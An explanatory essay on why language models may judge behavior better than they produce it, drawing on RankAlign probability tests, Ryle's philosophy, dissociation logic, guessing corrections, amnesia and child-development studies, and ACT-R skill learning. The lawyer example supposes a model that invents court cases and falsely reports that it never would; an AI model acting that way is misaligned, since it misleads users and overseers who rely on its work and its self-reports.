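# When a Model Can Recognize Good Behavior but Does Not Produce It

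## What it means for a model to judge better than it acts

A language model, a computer program that continues text, can both write and assess writing, and sometimes it is better at assessing. For example, if a user shows a model two replies to an angry customer and asks which is more tactful, it will usually pick the one most people would pick. If the user then asks the model to write its own reply, that reply may be worse than the one it picked.

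A *judgment-behavior gap* is a difference between how well a model judges a kind of behavior and how reliably it produces that behavior. *Evaluative judgments* are the model's verdicts that an answer or act is correct or incorrect, acceptable or not, or better or worse than another. *Generated behavior* is what the model writes or does when asked to do a task rather than assess an answer or act.

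People have similar trouble when they can explain a tennis serve but can't hit one. Psychologists separate *declarative knowledge*, which a person can state, from *procedural knowledge*, which a person shows in performance and may be unable to put into words. A model with a judgment-behavior gap may have the first kind and lack the second, but that depends largely on what was measured, because several different tasks are called judging and some gaps come from the test.

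### One network, both jobs

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any stretch of text it computes a probability for every token that might come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The numbers that fix this computation are the model's weights, and the same weights serve for writing a poem and for grading one. A verdict of "Yes" is one more token. (It does not follow that the same parts of the network do the work in both cases.)

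*RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses this to put judging and producing on a common scale. It tests production by measuring the probability *p* that a model continues "A poodle is a kind of" with "mammal". It tests judgment by asking the model whether a poodle is a mammal and measuring the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". It then converts each result to a log-odds score, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) for production and log(P(Yes)/P(No)) for judgment. If the model is consistent, the two scores should rise and fall together over many questions.

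A model's answers to yes-or-no questions often disagree with the text it is likely to produce. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, gave "Yes" more probability than "No" when asked whether a poodle is a mammal, yet "mammal" was a fairly unlikely continuation, ranking 554th among all the examples in the test. With olives, "fruit" was the most likely next token after "Olives are a kind of", but the model answered "No" when asked whether olives are fruit.

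The poodle example calls for some caution because "dog" also correctly completes the sentence. Each good alternative takes probability away from "mammal", whereas a yes/no question has only one correct answer. A low production score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model lacks the fact. This explanation fits the olive example less well, because there the model produced the answer and then denied it.

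Developers make a model by training it on a very large body of text to predict the next token. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on chosen examples or rewards, which changes its weights. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces outputs, a procedure scores them, and training shifts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. A *chain of thought* is the reasoning a model writes out before its answer or action. The model computes each token from all the text before it, so the written reasoning becomes input to whatever follows.

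With chain of thought, judging can become part of producing, because a model can draft an answer, find fault with it and replace it before the user sees anything. If a model may reason at length before giving a verdict but must answer immediately when it generates, comparing its performance on the two tasks partly measures the effect of the extra reasoning.

### Knowing that and knowing how

Gilbert Ryle drew the philosophical version of this distinction in *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945). He imagined a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorizes them all and can recite them on demand, but still plays badly. To call up the right maxim at the right moment, he would have to see which one fits the position and how to apply it, and a person can do that well or badly too.

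Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, turned this into a regress argument. Suppose that acting intelligently always meant first considering a rule. Considering a rule can itself be done intelligently or stupidly, so doing it intelligently would require considering a further rule, and nobody could ever begin. He concluded that knowing how to do something does not reduce to knowing that certain things are true. He added that there is no contradiction in calling someone "bad at practising what he is good at preaching", and mentioned critics who wrote admirable rules of prose in terrible prose.

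In *Knowing How* (2001), Stanley and Williamson replied that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. On their view, knowing how to swim is knowing, of some way of swimming, that it is a way to swim. A non-swimmer can learn this from an instructor who points at a swimmer, so defenders of the view add that the swimmer grasps the fact in a special, practical way. Many critics find this notion obscure, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*.

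Psychologists distinguish declarative from procedural memory. On the standard model, as De Brigard (2019) describes it, declarative memory depends on consciousness and is expressed in reports, while procedural memory does not depend on consciousness and is expressed in performance. A pharmacist's knowledge of what different drugs do is declarative. *Cognitive foundations of organizational learning* gives an example of a procedural cognitive skill, an interpreter's ability to translate speech while the speaker is still talking. According to *Behavioral Signatures of Memory Resources for Language*, declarative learning can take a single trial, whereas procedural learning is slow and shows only through a change in behavior. The contrast between report and performance can be applied to language models, but the criterion of consciousness doesn't help classify what a model does unless one has already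 settled whether models are conscious.

Ryle treated passing judgment as "just another special activity" that can be done well or badly, rather than grouping it with reports and declarative knowledge. He thought a competent critic of embroidery must at least know how to sew, but he added two qualifications. A sailor boy may be able to tie complex knots and see whether someone else is tying them wrongly without being able to describe how to tie them. Appreciating a performance also takes less competence than giving one, so a good drama critic may be an indifferent playwright.

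A correct verdict does not show that a model has declarative knowledge of the standard it applied, just as the sailor boy's ability to spot a bad knot does not show that he could write the manual. And if judging good behavior takes less competence than producing it, one half-learned skill is enough to create a gap between a model's judgment and its behavior. The model may have two kinds of knowledge, but the gap alone is weak evidence of that.

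### Four things that pass for judgment

Suppose a lawyer asks a model for a brief, and the model tends to invent court cases. There are at least four ways to find out what the model "knows" about this fault, and they may give different results.

The lawyer can give the model a brief someone else wrote and ask whether the citations are sound. The model is then judging another's answer, as a critic does. The text is finished, so the model only has to find what is wrong with it.

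The lawyer can also ask whether a brief may contain invented cases, and the model will answer no. It is stating a general norm, not judging a particular brief. It can do this without being able to tell an invented case from a real one, just as Ryle's chess pupil could recite his maxims without being able to apply them.

The lawyer might instead ask whether the model would ever invent a case. The answer is a *self-report*, a statement by a model about its own values or how it would act. Whether it is true depends on the model's *disposition*, a stable tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions. Ryle's example was glass, which can be brittle without ever breaking, because "brittle" means that it would shatter if struck. He also described a skater who insists that the ice will hold him but stays at the edge of the pond. Similarly, "I would never invent a case" may express an excellent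 norm but wrongly predict what the model would do.

Finally, the lawyer can wait until the brief is done and ask the model to check it. Ryle held that people's appraisals of their own performances do not differ in kind from their appraisals of other people's. This may not hold for models and should be tested, because the text from which a model computes its verdict includes its own draft and perhaps the reasoning that led to it.

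The failures also mean different things. A model that condemns invented cases in general but writes them anyway may be unable to recognize one. If it reliably catches them in other people's briefs, it has that ability, and what needs explaining is why the ability works in checking but not in writing. If the model predicted that it wouldn't invent cases and then did, it also gave wrong information about itself. A researcher who reports only that a model "knows" better than it acts leaves out which of these happened.

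### When one ability fails and another survives

Researchers who study brain injury call such a pattern a *dissociation*, meaning that one ability is impaired or absent while another is spared. A dissociation is *double* when the reverse pattern also appears, usually in a second patient. Davies's *Double Dissociation* gives a classic example from memory research. A patient known as HM could repeat a short string of digits but could not commit new events to long-term memory, while another, KF, could recall barely one digit but learned new material normally.

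A single dissociation is weak evidence for two separate systems, because one of the tasks may be harder. Davies takes an example from the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice, a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. The damage has left a single system with enough resources for common words but too few for rare ones, and nobody would infer that the brain has a separate system for each. Shallice called this kind of pattern a *resource artefact*.

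A yes/no verdict has two possible outcomes, while a free-text answer has an enormous number, nearly all of them wrong. A small model, or one partway through its training, could therefore judge correctly but fail to generate a correct answer, even if it draws on the same knowledge for both.

Two patients can appear to show a double dissociation even when one system serves both tasks. Suppose performance on task I holds up under mild damage and then collapses, while performance on task II declines steadily. With invented figures, a mildly damaged patient might score 90 on task I and 60 on task II, and a severely damaged one 10 and 30. The first patient does better on task I than on task II and the second does the reverse, but the second scores lower on both because the damage is more severe. To rule out this explanation, each patient must outscore the other on one of the tasks.

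For two models, this means that the better judge must also be the worse generator. It is not enough for one model to judge better than it generates and the other to generate better than it judges. The same test applies to two versions of one model that were fine-tuned differently.

A double dissociation does not prove that two tasks use separate systems. Both tasks might use the same two components, with one task depending more on the first and the other more on the second. Partial damage to one component or the other would then produce the same pattern. Shallice pointed out that two people with blind spots in different parts of the visual field show a double dissociation, although it makes little sense to assign those parts to separate systems. Davies concludes that such arguments work as inference to the best explanation. A double dissociation therefore supports a theory only to the extent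 that rival explanations are worse.

### What guessing earns

There is a more elementary trap. Suppose a researcher puts 100 questions to a model in two forms. In one the model writes the answer. In the other it sees a proposed answer, right for half of the questions and wrong for the rest, and says yes or no. The results are these:

| | Judged correctly | Judged wrongly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
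| Generated correctly | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| Generated wrongly | 35 | 25 | 60 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The model judges 70 of 100 items correctly and generates correct answers to 40, an apparent gap of 30 points. But random guessing would get about 50 of the verdicts right and almost none of the open questions. To correct for this, suppose the model knows the verdict on a share *k* of the items and guesses on the rest at even odds. Its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/2. Setting that equal to 0.70 gives *k* = (0.70 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.40, so the corrected judgment score is 40%, the same as the generation score.

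The table shows that the model got 60 items wrong when it had to write the answer. Guessing alone would yield about 30 correct verdicts on those items, and the model gave 35. By the same formula, it recognized about ten answers that it failed to produce. It also misjudged five of the 40 answers that it did produce, which suggests that it was guessing on about ten of those. These two mismatches cancel in the totals. With so few items, the surplus of five correct verdicts could be luck, so one would want a larger test before drawing conclusions from it. Any such test has to give the model the same items in both forms.

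The correction also depends on the proposed answers. If they are all correct, a model that accepts every answer gets a perfect score. This matters in practice because most question-answering datasets supply only correct answers, as Rodriguez and colleagues note. Absurd wrong answers also inflate the score. A model can reject "a poodle is a kind of teapot" with almost no information about poodles, and the formula will count the rejection as knowledge. The test is fairer when the wrong answers are ones the model tends to give. A theory of two kinds of knowledge has something to explain only if a gap remains after matching the items and correcting for chance.

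## How people come to know better than they act

Human cases are useful here because researchers can sometimes find out why a person's conduct didn't match their knowledge. Some small children break a rule they have just repeated, and some adults do the same after damage to the front of the brain. These cases resemble the gap in models more closely than the best-known cases, patients with amnesia, who can do things they don't remember learning. Amnesia shows the opposite gap, though it supplies much of the evidence that the brain handles declarative and procedural knowledge separately.

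### Skills without memories

HM, the patient who could repeat digits but not remember new events, had lost tissue from both temporal lobes in an operation for epilepsy. The psychologist Brenda Milner asked him to trace the outline of a star while watching in a mirror, with his arm hidden from direct view. People find this hard at first because they keep moving their hand in the wrong direction. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* (Stanley and Krakauer, 2013) recounts that HM improved over three days, although each day he did not remember the task or even find it familiar.

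Gabrieli, Corkin and colleagues (1993) tested mirror tracing in patients with amnesia and patients with Alzheimer's disease. Both groups remembered the sessions poorly, but they learned the skill and kept it from one day to the next as well as healthy people did. The skill also carried over to a new pattern, and HM, a patient with amnesia, still had it after a year. The review *Procedural Learning and Memory Rehabilitation in Korsakoff's Syndrome* describes a similar result. Nine patients with Korsakoff's, a memory disorder, learned to keep a stylus on a moving metal target, as did nine controls, though later studies of the disorder have had mixed results.

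Some of the spared skills do not depend on steering a hand. Cohen and Squire (1980) had amnesic patients read mirror-reversed words. The patients improved as fast as controls and kept the skill for at least three months. Cohen and Squire used Ryle's terms, knowing how and knowing that, for the difference between what the patients could still learn and what they could not. In Reber and Squire's *Parallel brain systems for learning with and without awareness* (1994), amnesic patients responded to signals that followed a hidden repeating sequence, and their reactions sped up as much as those of controls.

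All of these are single dissociations, and remembering a session may just be harder than getting better at a task. Researchers looked for patients with the reverse pattern with the weather prediction task, in which a participant sees one, two or three of four tarot cards, guesses rain or sunshine, and then learns which it was. *What Is the Weather Prediction Task Good for?* reports that one card goes with rain 75% of the time, another goes with sunshine 75% of the time, and the other two favor one outcome only slightly, 57% to 43%. Nobody can be right every time, but people improve from chance to 70–80% correct, according to *Self-insight in probabilistic categorization*.

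Knowlton, Mangels and Squire (1996), in *A neostriatal habit learning system in humans*, gave this task to amnesic patients and to patients with Parkinson's disease, which affects the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. The amnesic patients learned to forecast normally but remembered little of the training. The Parkinson's patients remembered the training but did not learn to forecast. Each group did better than the other on one measure, so greater overall damage in one group does not explain the result. The amnesic patients' success may have limits, however, since *Effect of emotion on hippocampal-dependent associative binding* describes them as unimpaired "at least during the first 50 trials".

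### One learning system or two

Many psychologists took such results to mean that people have a second learning system, one that picks up rules without awareness. Shanks and St. John (1994), in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, reviewed the evidence from healthy people and concluded that nobody had satisfactorily shown that such a system exists. They accepted a different division, between slowly working out rules and quickly memorizing examples. They mainly criticized how experimenters test what a person knows.

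The information criterion requires experimenters to ask about the knowledge that actually improves performance. In a study by Lewicki and colleagues, people pressed a button to show which quarter of a screen held a target. The target's place on every seventh trial depended on its places on four of the previous six. People got faster over thousands of trials, yet none could report the rules. But they didn't need the full rules to get faster. For example, when the target was in one particular quarter on the sixth trial, it was twice as likely to appear next in either of two quarters as in either of the other two. A participant who had noticed only this could respond faster, but the experimenters would still have counted them as unaware.

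Shanks and St. John also required the test of awareness to be at least as sensitive as the test of performance, which they called the sensitivity criterion. People in the button task performed with the screen and keys in front of them, at the rhythm they had practised, but then had to describe what they knew in a quite different setting. The same knowledge could therefore show up in the first test and not in the second.

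An experiment by Hayes and Broadbent (1988) seemed to offer better evidence. People typed attitudes such as "polite" into a computer and tried to make it respond in a friendly way. In one version, the computer's mood depended on what the person had just typed, and people could explain this well. In the other, it depended on what they had typed a turn earlier, and people explained it poorly. The experimenters then changed the rule. This disrupted performance more in the second version, but when participants also had to produce random letters or digits, it disrupted performance more in the first. We would expect this if only the first version relied on a conscious system with limited capacity. Green and Shanks (1993) repeated the experiment and found no such difference.

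As for amnesia, Shanks and St. John thought it largely beside the point. A person may forget a training session and still know, when tested, what predicts what. HM could not recall tracing a star, but that does not mean he was unable to say how to trace one. Stanley and Krakauer press the same point with a detail that retellings often leave out: HM received spoken instructions every time and was able to use them. What he forgot was that he had used them. (This is the Stanley who, with Williamson, replied to Ryle.)

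HM's improvement at the mirror task is also hard to explain by automatic adjustment alone. People automatically adjust their reaching movements when their aim is off, but in a mirror this adjustment pushes the hand the wrong way. *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training* reports that it works against performance even after a few days of practice.

Another amnesic patient, LSJ, had been skilled in art, music, flying and driving. She lost much of her general knowledge, including who had made famous works of art, but kept facts connected with her skills, according to a paper quoted in Neuroscience News' *How a Woman With Amnesia Defies Conventional Wisdom About Memory*. If memory for facts were wholly separate from memory for skills, damage to her memory for facts should not have spared those facts in particular.

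A rival account assumes a single learning system but changes its learning rate, the amount by which each experience shifts what a person has learned. At a low rate, a single event leaves almost no trace, but hundreds of similar trials add up. *Rapidly Measuring the Speed of Unconscious Learning* reports that Shanks and colleagues fitted data from complex tasks by giving amnesic patients a lower rate than healthy people. The paper itself concludes that amnesics learn quickly, so both sides support the idea of an altered rate but disagree about its direction. Ritchie (2006) notes in *Amnesia, Memory, and the Implicit/Explicit Learning Distinction* that Kinder and Shanks also simulated amnesic results with connectionist models that had no separate learning systems. Connectionist models are networks of simple units that learn by changing the strength of their connections, and language models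 belong to the same broad family.

Defenders of two systems can reply that a lower learning rate in amnesia does not explain the Parkinson's patients. This is a good reply, but a single system with two learning rates can also produce a double dissociation. If a card goes with rain 75% of the time, a slow learner who has averaged over many trials will always say rain and be right 75% of the time. A very fast learner will mostly repeat the last outcome and be right about 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), but will remember a single event much better. This simplified example is not a theory of Parkinson's disease, but it is the kind of rival explanation that Davies says one has to beat.

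The weather task may also be the wrong test of procedural learning. In *Cortico-striatal contributions to category learning*, Price found that healthy older adults also did poorly on the task, and concluded that it depends on explicit processes. *Self-insight in probabilistic categorization* argues that learning on the task isn't implicit in children either.

Brain damage seems able to take away memory of a training session and leave the benefit of the training. It is much less certain that the benefit comes from a system cut off from everything the person can state. These patients also differ from a model that recognizes good behavior but does not produce it. HM showed the reverse pattern, because his performance was better than his account of it. The Parkinson's patients remembered the session well and performed badly, which looks closer to the model's problem, but they did not remember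 which cards meant rain. There is no reason to think they would have been good at judging someone else's forecasts.

### When the skill is missing

An adult learning English can explain that a verb takes an *s* after "she" and then say "she walk to work". The learner knows the rule but can't yet apply it at the speed of conversation, much as Ryle's chess pupil knows maxims he can't apply in play. When writing with enough time, the same learner may get every verb right by checking each sentence against the rule.

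A gap between knowing and acting that closes gradually with practice is a sign of a missing skill. Repeating the rule won't help much, because the learner can already recite it, and a reward won't help much either. In John Anderson's theory of knowledge compilation, which covers this kind of case, practice turns stated knowledge into rules the learner can apply without recalling that knowledge.

If a researcher pays people for correct verbs and lets them speak as slowly as they like, they may slow down and check, and a lack of skill will look like a lack of effort. The researcher should therefore fix the pace. Failure to improve with practice doesn't rule out a missing skill, since the Parkinson's patients practised forecasting and did not learn it.

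### When control fails

In other cases the person clearly has the skill but doesn't use it at the right moment. The standard example is a card game that Zelazo, Frye and Rapus (1996) gave to young children. The child sorts cards showing blue trucks and red stars into two boxes, one marked with a red truck and the other with a blue star. Every card matches one box by colour and the other by shape. The child first sorts by one feature, such as shape, and does it perfectly. Then the experimenter says they are now playing the colour game. A three-year-old can point to the blue star when asked where the blue ones go, but still puts a blue truck with the red truck.

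*The development of executive function in early childhood* (Zelazo, Muller and colleagues, 2003) reports that children keep sorting by the old rule even when the experimenter tells them the new one before every card. By five they typically switch without trouble. The mistake can also last a long time. Garcia and Dick (2013), in *Stuck in the moment*, brought preschoolers back after a week or a month and gave them only the second rule, and about 70% still sorted by the first.

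The evidence is against poor memory as an explanation. Zelazo and colleagues found that three- and four-year-olds could usually handle four rules at once if the rules did not conflict. *Age-related asynchrony of knowledge and action* (1991) reports an experiment with three groups of 12 children aged about 32 months. One group answered questions about the rules, one sorted, and one sorted with memory aids. The first group did better than the other two, and the aids made no difference.

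Zelazo and colleagues think the children lack a rule about rules. To switch, a child must represent something like "if this is the colour game, blue goes here; if it is the shape game, trucks go there". A three-year-old can hold either pair of instructions but can't place both under a higher rule that selects between them. Kirkham, Cruess and Diamond (2003), in *Helping children apply their knowledge to their behavior on a dimension-switching task*, propose a simpler explanation, attentional inertia. Once a child has been thinking of the card as a truck, the child keeps attending to its shape. They point out that adults, who can certainly represent the higher rule, still respond more slowly just after a switch.

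To test this, Kirkham and colleagues gave 119 children one of four versions of the game. In the standard version, the experimenter named the relevant feature of each card ("Here's a blue one"), and 8 of 19 three-year-olds switched successfully. In another version, the experimenter asked "What's this one?" and the child named the feature, and 14 of 18 switched. Both versions used the same information and the same rule, and all the children heard the rule or answered questions about it before each card. When sorted cards lay face up, so that the old matches stayed in view, only a quarter of three-year-olds switched, and success among four-year-olds fell from 92% to 57%. The groups were small, but the changes went in the directions Kirkham and colleagues had predicted.

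Other findings that Kirkham and colleagues describe suggest that three-year-olds are an imperfect example of a judgment-behavior gap. "Where do the blue ones go?" is an easy question, since it doesn't mention shape and only one box shows anything blue. When Munakata and Yerys (2001) asked about both features at once, as in "Where do the blue trucks go?", three-year-olds answered incorrectly as well as sorting incorrectly. And when children watched a puppet sort, they "corrected" it when it correctly switched to the new rule and approved when it kept to the old one.

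So these children can state the norm, but they are poor judges of a particular act. Much of the apparent gap between what they know and what they do comes from comparing an easy question with a harder task. When they are asked to judge the same conflict they face when sorting, they fail at both judging and sorting. A researcher who asks a model whether some kind of behavior is acceptable, and then gives it a task that encourages that behavior, may be making the same comparison.

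Adults with frontal damage show this gap more clearly. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a person sorts cards by colour, shape or number and must work out the rule from being told "right" or "wrong". After a run of correct answers, the rule changes without warning. Milner tested patients after surgeons had removed frontal tissue. *Brenda Milner* (2022), an account of that research, calls her 1964 chapter the first systematic study of how such operations affect thinking. Her patients often kept to the old rule. Kirkham and colleagues say that some of them could state the new rule while still sorting by the old one, and that frontal patients can become visibly agitated as they make these errors. Such patients seem at some level to recognize their own mistakes, unlike the children who approved of the puppet's.

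John Duncan and colleagues (1996) found something similar in people without brain damage. Participants read out letters from one side of a screen until a small sign showed which side to read next. Some ignored the sign, though they could repeat the instruction afterwards. Duncan called this goal neglect. It was more common in people who scored low on reasoning tests and in patients with frontal damage.

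In the card game, restating the rule did little, but getting the child to name the relevant feature just before acting helped much more. A reminder therefore has to be the right kind to correct a failure of control. The sign of such a failure is quick improvement, without long practice, when something directs attention at the moment of action.

Practice is a less reliable way to tell the causes apart, because it can help here too. Van Bers (2014) describes a study in which Espinet and colleagues trained children who had failed the card game to reflect on its rules, and their performance improved. The first half of the game gives better evidence that children already had the skill. Nearly all the children sorted by the first feature without a mistake, whether that was colour or shape. Three-year-olds can also switch when the new cards show none of the old features, for example from sorting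 by red and blue to sorting yellow flowers and green cars by shape. This suggests they can do each part of the task when nothing prompts them to sort by the other rule.

### When another motive wins

A child may also know the rule, be quite able to follow it, and prefer not to. Smith, Blake and Harris (2013), in *I Should but I Won't*, gave children aged three to eight four scented stickers each. Some could give any number of them to a child who would come to the museum later. Others said how many they *should* give. In a second study, a further 59 children predicted how many they *would* give. An equal split is two stickers, and the averages were these:

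| Age | Should give | Would give | Did give |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | 1.76 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| 5–6 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 1.15 |
| 7–8 | 2.00 | 2.09 | 1.71 |

Even the youngest children endorsed a nearly equal split, but on average they gave half a sticker. Each column comes from different children, so we can't tell from the table whether any child fell short of his or her own standard. But the children who shared stickers also said how many another child should share, and 70% of the youngest gave less than that, compared with 24% of the oldest.

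Smith and colleagues used these results to test several possible excuses for the younger children's behavior. The children said that they should share equally too, so they did not seem to think the rule applied only to others. They also did not seem to be acting selfishly because they expected other children to do the same. The three- and four-year-olds guessed that another child had given them 2.82 stickers on average, which is more than half, though this may have been wishful thinking.

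A last-moment loss of self-control doesn't seem to explain why the children shared so little. The experimenters had them play games of self-restraint, such as saying "night" to a picture of the sun. Children who did better at this game shared slightly more, but the link disappeared once the analysis took age into account. The children's predictions also count against a loss of control. Children who planned to be fair and then gave in to temptation should have predicted an equal split, but the younger ones predicted that they would keep most of the stickers, and they were roughly right. Only 11 of the youngest children actually had stickers to share, too few to establish how accurate the predictions were, but there was no sign that they had meant to share equally.

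Children of the same age gave different answers to "What should you do?" and "What would you do?", and their answers to the second question were closer to what they did. Asking only the first question would have made the three-year-olds look as fair as the eight-year-olds, so the result is useful for anyone who wants to predict behavior from what people say.

Smith and colleagues think that as children grow older, they give the norm more weight when following it means giving something up. They also asked the children to explain their choices after sharing. Fairness or kindness appeared in 20% of the youngest children's classifiable explanations and 81% of the oldest children's, and this difference statistically accounted for the effect of age on sharing. This part of the argument is weaker because the children explained themselves only after choosing, and a child who has just kept all four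 stickers can hardly give fairness as the reason. The reasons tracked the number of stickers shared so closely (a standardized coefficient of 0.96) that they may mostly redescribe the choice. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that other models could fit the data.

If a competing motive is the cause, the gap should shrink when people have less to lose by acting well. A cross-cultural study that Smith and colleagues describe comes close to testing this. In most of the cultures, children as young as three divided things equally between two dolls. When the children were recipients themselves and sharing meant giving something up, they kept more. They could evidently divide things fairly, and they did so without training or a reminder when they had nothing to lose.

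Adults fall short of their own plans too, and psychologists call this the intention-behavior gap. Webb and Sheeran (2006) pooled 47 experiments that had succeeded in changing what people intended to do. On average, intentions shifted by 0.66 of a standard deviation, but behavior by only 0.36. Competing motives don't explain all of this shortfall. Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006) reviewed 94 tests of a simple remedy, in which people decide in advance when and where they will act ("if it is seven o'clock, I will go for a run"). Such plans had a medium-to-large effect on whether people reached their goals. The plans work as a cue at the moment of action, so at least some of these people wanted to act and needed help getting started. The younger children in the sticker study had a different problem, since they never expected to share equally.

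### The patient who passed every test

The patient EVR doesn't fit any of these causes neatly. He was a successful professional and family man until surgeons removed a tumour, along with tissue from the lower middle part of both frontal lobes. His intelligence scores stayed high, but he went bankrupt, could not keep a job and divorced twice. Saver and Damasio (1991) tested whether he had lost his knowledge of how to behave by asking him to think of ways to handle awkward social situations, foresee the consequences and reason about moral dilemmas. He did as well as healthy people or better.

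He had managed his life well for years before the operation, so he had once had the skill. He performed normally on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, so his trouble was not the kind of failed control that Milner had found. He also did not seem to be choosing some other goal over the ones he stated. Damasio proposed that emotion no longer marked bad options as bad, which would mean that he had lost a motive without a stronger one taking its place.

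The tests may also have been too easy, because EVR only had to say what a person might do in a situation already described to him. He never had to choose one option and face the consequences. The card game had the same kind of mismatch, since the question about the rule left out the conflict that made sorting hard. But the gap between EVR's answers and his behavior is harder to dismiss, because he kept making similar mistakes in his life despite severe losses.

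## How human practice turns stated knowledge into skill

An English learner who can recite the rule but says "she walk to work" usually starts to get the verb right after enough conversation. In papers published in 1982 and 1987, the psychologist John Anderson proposed that this happens through *knowledge compilation*, a process he named after the way programs translate readable computer code into instructions a machine can run directly. If he is right, practicing one use of a piece of knowledge, such as judging, may do little to improve another, such as producing. The evidence for that part of the theory is mixed.

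### Following instructions one step at a time

Knowledge compilation is part of ACT-R, a theory of the mind that researchers can run as a computer program. ACT-R has a declarative memory for facts and experiences and a procedural memory for if-then rules (Laird, 2022, *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*). A small working memory holds the current goal and whatever the person has just seen or recalled. Several rules may fit the contents of working memory, but ACT-R applies only one at a time. In models of human behavior, each step takes about 50 milliseconds.

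In ACT-R, a person can use a fact only after a rule retrieves it from memory. Beginners have no rules specific to a new task, so they use general ones, such as "follow the next instruction" or "copy a similar example". This is slow, and it goes wrong whenever they can't recall a fact they need.

Anderson (1985), in *Skill Acquisition*, follows BR, a student learning the programming language LISP. After about five hours of practice, she had to define a function called FIRST, which returns the first item in a list. She had a template for definitions and a worked example that converts Fahrenheit to centigrade, and she copied the example piece by piece. Part of the example was in parentheses, so she put parentheses around the matching part of her function, where they caused an error. More than half of the students who used Anderson's computer-based LISP tutor made the same mistake.

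BR then wrote SECOND, a harder function that returns the second item, but she finished it much faster. The tutor's students improved in the same way. From the first problem to the second, their median errors in the opening of the definition fell from two to none, and their median time to type it fell from 237 seconds to 96. Anderson attributes this to new rules they gained from solving the first problem, which already contained what they had previously had to look up.

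### How two rules become one

Taatgen and Lee (2003), in *Production Compilation*, work through an example from a simulated air traffic control task. A beginner has memorized two facts. To land a plane, one must look at Hold Level 1, which is an area of the screen, and Hold Level 1 is at the bottom left. The beginner also has these general rules:

- Rule 1: If there is a task to do, recall the next instruction for it.
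- Rule 2: If the recalled instruction is to look at some place, recall where that place is.

When there is a plane to land, rule 1 brings back the instruction about Hold Level 1, and then rule 2 acts on it. ACT-R can merge the two rules by joining the condition of the first to the action of the second and writing the recalled instruction into the result:

- Merged rule: If there is a plane to land, recall where Hold Level 1 is.

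The beginner no longer has to recall the instruction. A third general rule moves the eyes to a recalled location, and merging it with the new rule gives "If there is a plane to land, look at the bottom left of the screen." The beginner can now do in one step, without recalling anything, what used to take three steps and two recalled facts. The merger doesn't erase the instruction, so the person may still be able to state it.

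Anderson's original theory had two separate processes. *Proceduralization* built a fact into a rule, and *composition* merged rules that acted one after another. According to Taatgen and Lee, Anderson later abandoned this version, partly because it lacked empirical support and partly because some of the learned rules sent the program into endless loops. This version was also too powerful, because it could turn the steps for adding three numbers into one rule that added any three numbers at once, which people can't do even with a lot of experience.

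The replacement, *production compilation*, does both jobs together and allows each rule at most one request to declarative memory. Someone who often adds 1, 2 and 3 can learn to answer 6 immediately, but this doesn't help with 9, 3 and 4. Whitehill (2013), in *Understanding ACT-R*, complained that the theory did not specify the conditions for proceduralization. In production compilation, however, it can occur whenever two rules act in succession and the first recalls a fact.

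Anderson describes an experiment with Jean McKendree that tested whether people merge steps. In LISP, CAR returns the first item of a list and CDR returns everything after the first item. Participants worked out the results of pairs such as CAR applied to the result of CDR, and some pairs appeared three times as often as others. Each single function appeared equally often, and the lists changed every time. Over four days, participants took an average of 6.55 seconds for the common pairs and 8.61 seconds for the rare ones. They had evidently learned something about the pairs themselves, as one would expect if they had merged the two steps.

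### A new rule has to earn its place

A merged rule isn't always a good one. *Why do children learn to say "Broke"?* (Taatgen and Anderson, 2002) describes a model of how children learn the English past tense. At first the model can retrieve a stored past tense, copy the pattern of another verb, or leave the verb unchanged. Copying uses two rules, one that takes the ending from a stored example, such as "worked", and one that keeps the verb's stem. When the model merges them, the example's *-ed* becomes part of a new rule that forms the past tense by adding *-ed*.

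The new rule starts with a lower estimated value than the rules it came from, but random variation gives it a chance to be tried. It does well because it takes less effort than finding an example and copying it. The model also learns a rule that adds no ending, but that rule drops out of use because it never gains enough value. Recalling the right form remains the best strategy, so the model produces "broke" when it can recall that form and "breaked" when it can't. The mistakes become rarer without correction, as the model receives more examples and recalls the irregular verbs better.

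Later versions of ACT-R use a simpler measure of a rule's value, called *utility*:

U(n) = U(n − 1) + a[R − U(n − 1)]

Here U(n) is the rule's utility after *n* updates, R is the target, and *a* is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Each update moves the utility a fraction *a* of the remaining distance to the target. With *a* = 0.2 and a target of 10, a new rule that starts at 0 reaches 2 after one repetition, 3.6 after two, 6.7 after five and 8.9 after ten.

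At first, each time the person goes through the old steps, the new rule's utility moves closer to that of the old rule it would replace. The choice between them is partly random. If each point of difference in utility multiplies the odds of choosing the higher-utility rule by about 2.7, and the old rule has a utility of 10, the person will use the new rule about 4% of the time after five repetitions and about a quarter of the time after ten. The new rule's utility can exceed the old rule's only if using it brings larger rewards, which may happen because it reaches the goal sooner. So on this theory a person can have learned a good rule and still mostly do things the old way.

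Compilation also speeds up whatever the person practises. Anderson warns that students who copy correct answers will get better at copying, not at working out answers.

### The shape of the learning curve

Practice makes people much faster at first and only slightly faster later. Psychologists often describe this with a power law, *T* = *bN*^(−*c*), where *T* is the time taken on the *N*th attempt, *b* is the time for the first attempt, and *c* determines how steeply the time falls. If *b* is 20 seconds and *c* is 0.4, the tenth attempt takes 8.0 seconds, the hundredth 3.2 and the thousandth 1.3. Each tenfold increase in practice cuts the time by 60%, so the 900 attempts after the hundredth save less than two seconds.

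Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort argued in *The Power Law Repealed* (2000) that the power curve comes from averaging different people together. They fitted curves to 7,910 series of practice times from 475 people and found that an exponential curve described individuals better. On an exponential curve, time falls by the same percentage with every attempt, whereas on a power curve the percentage gets smaller.

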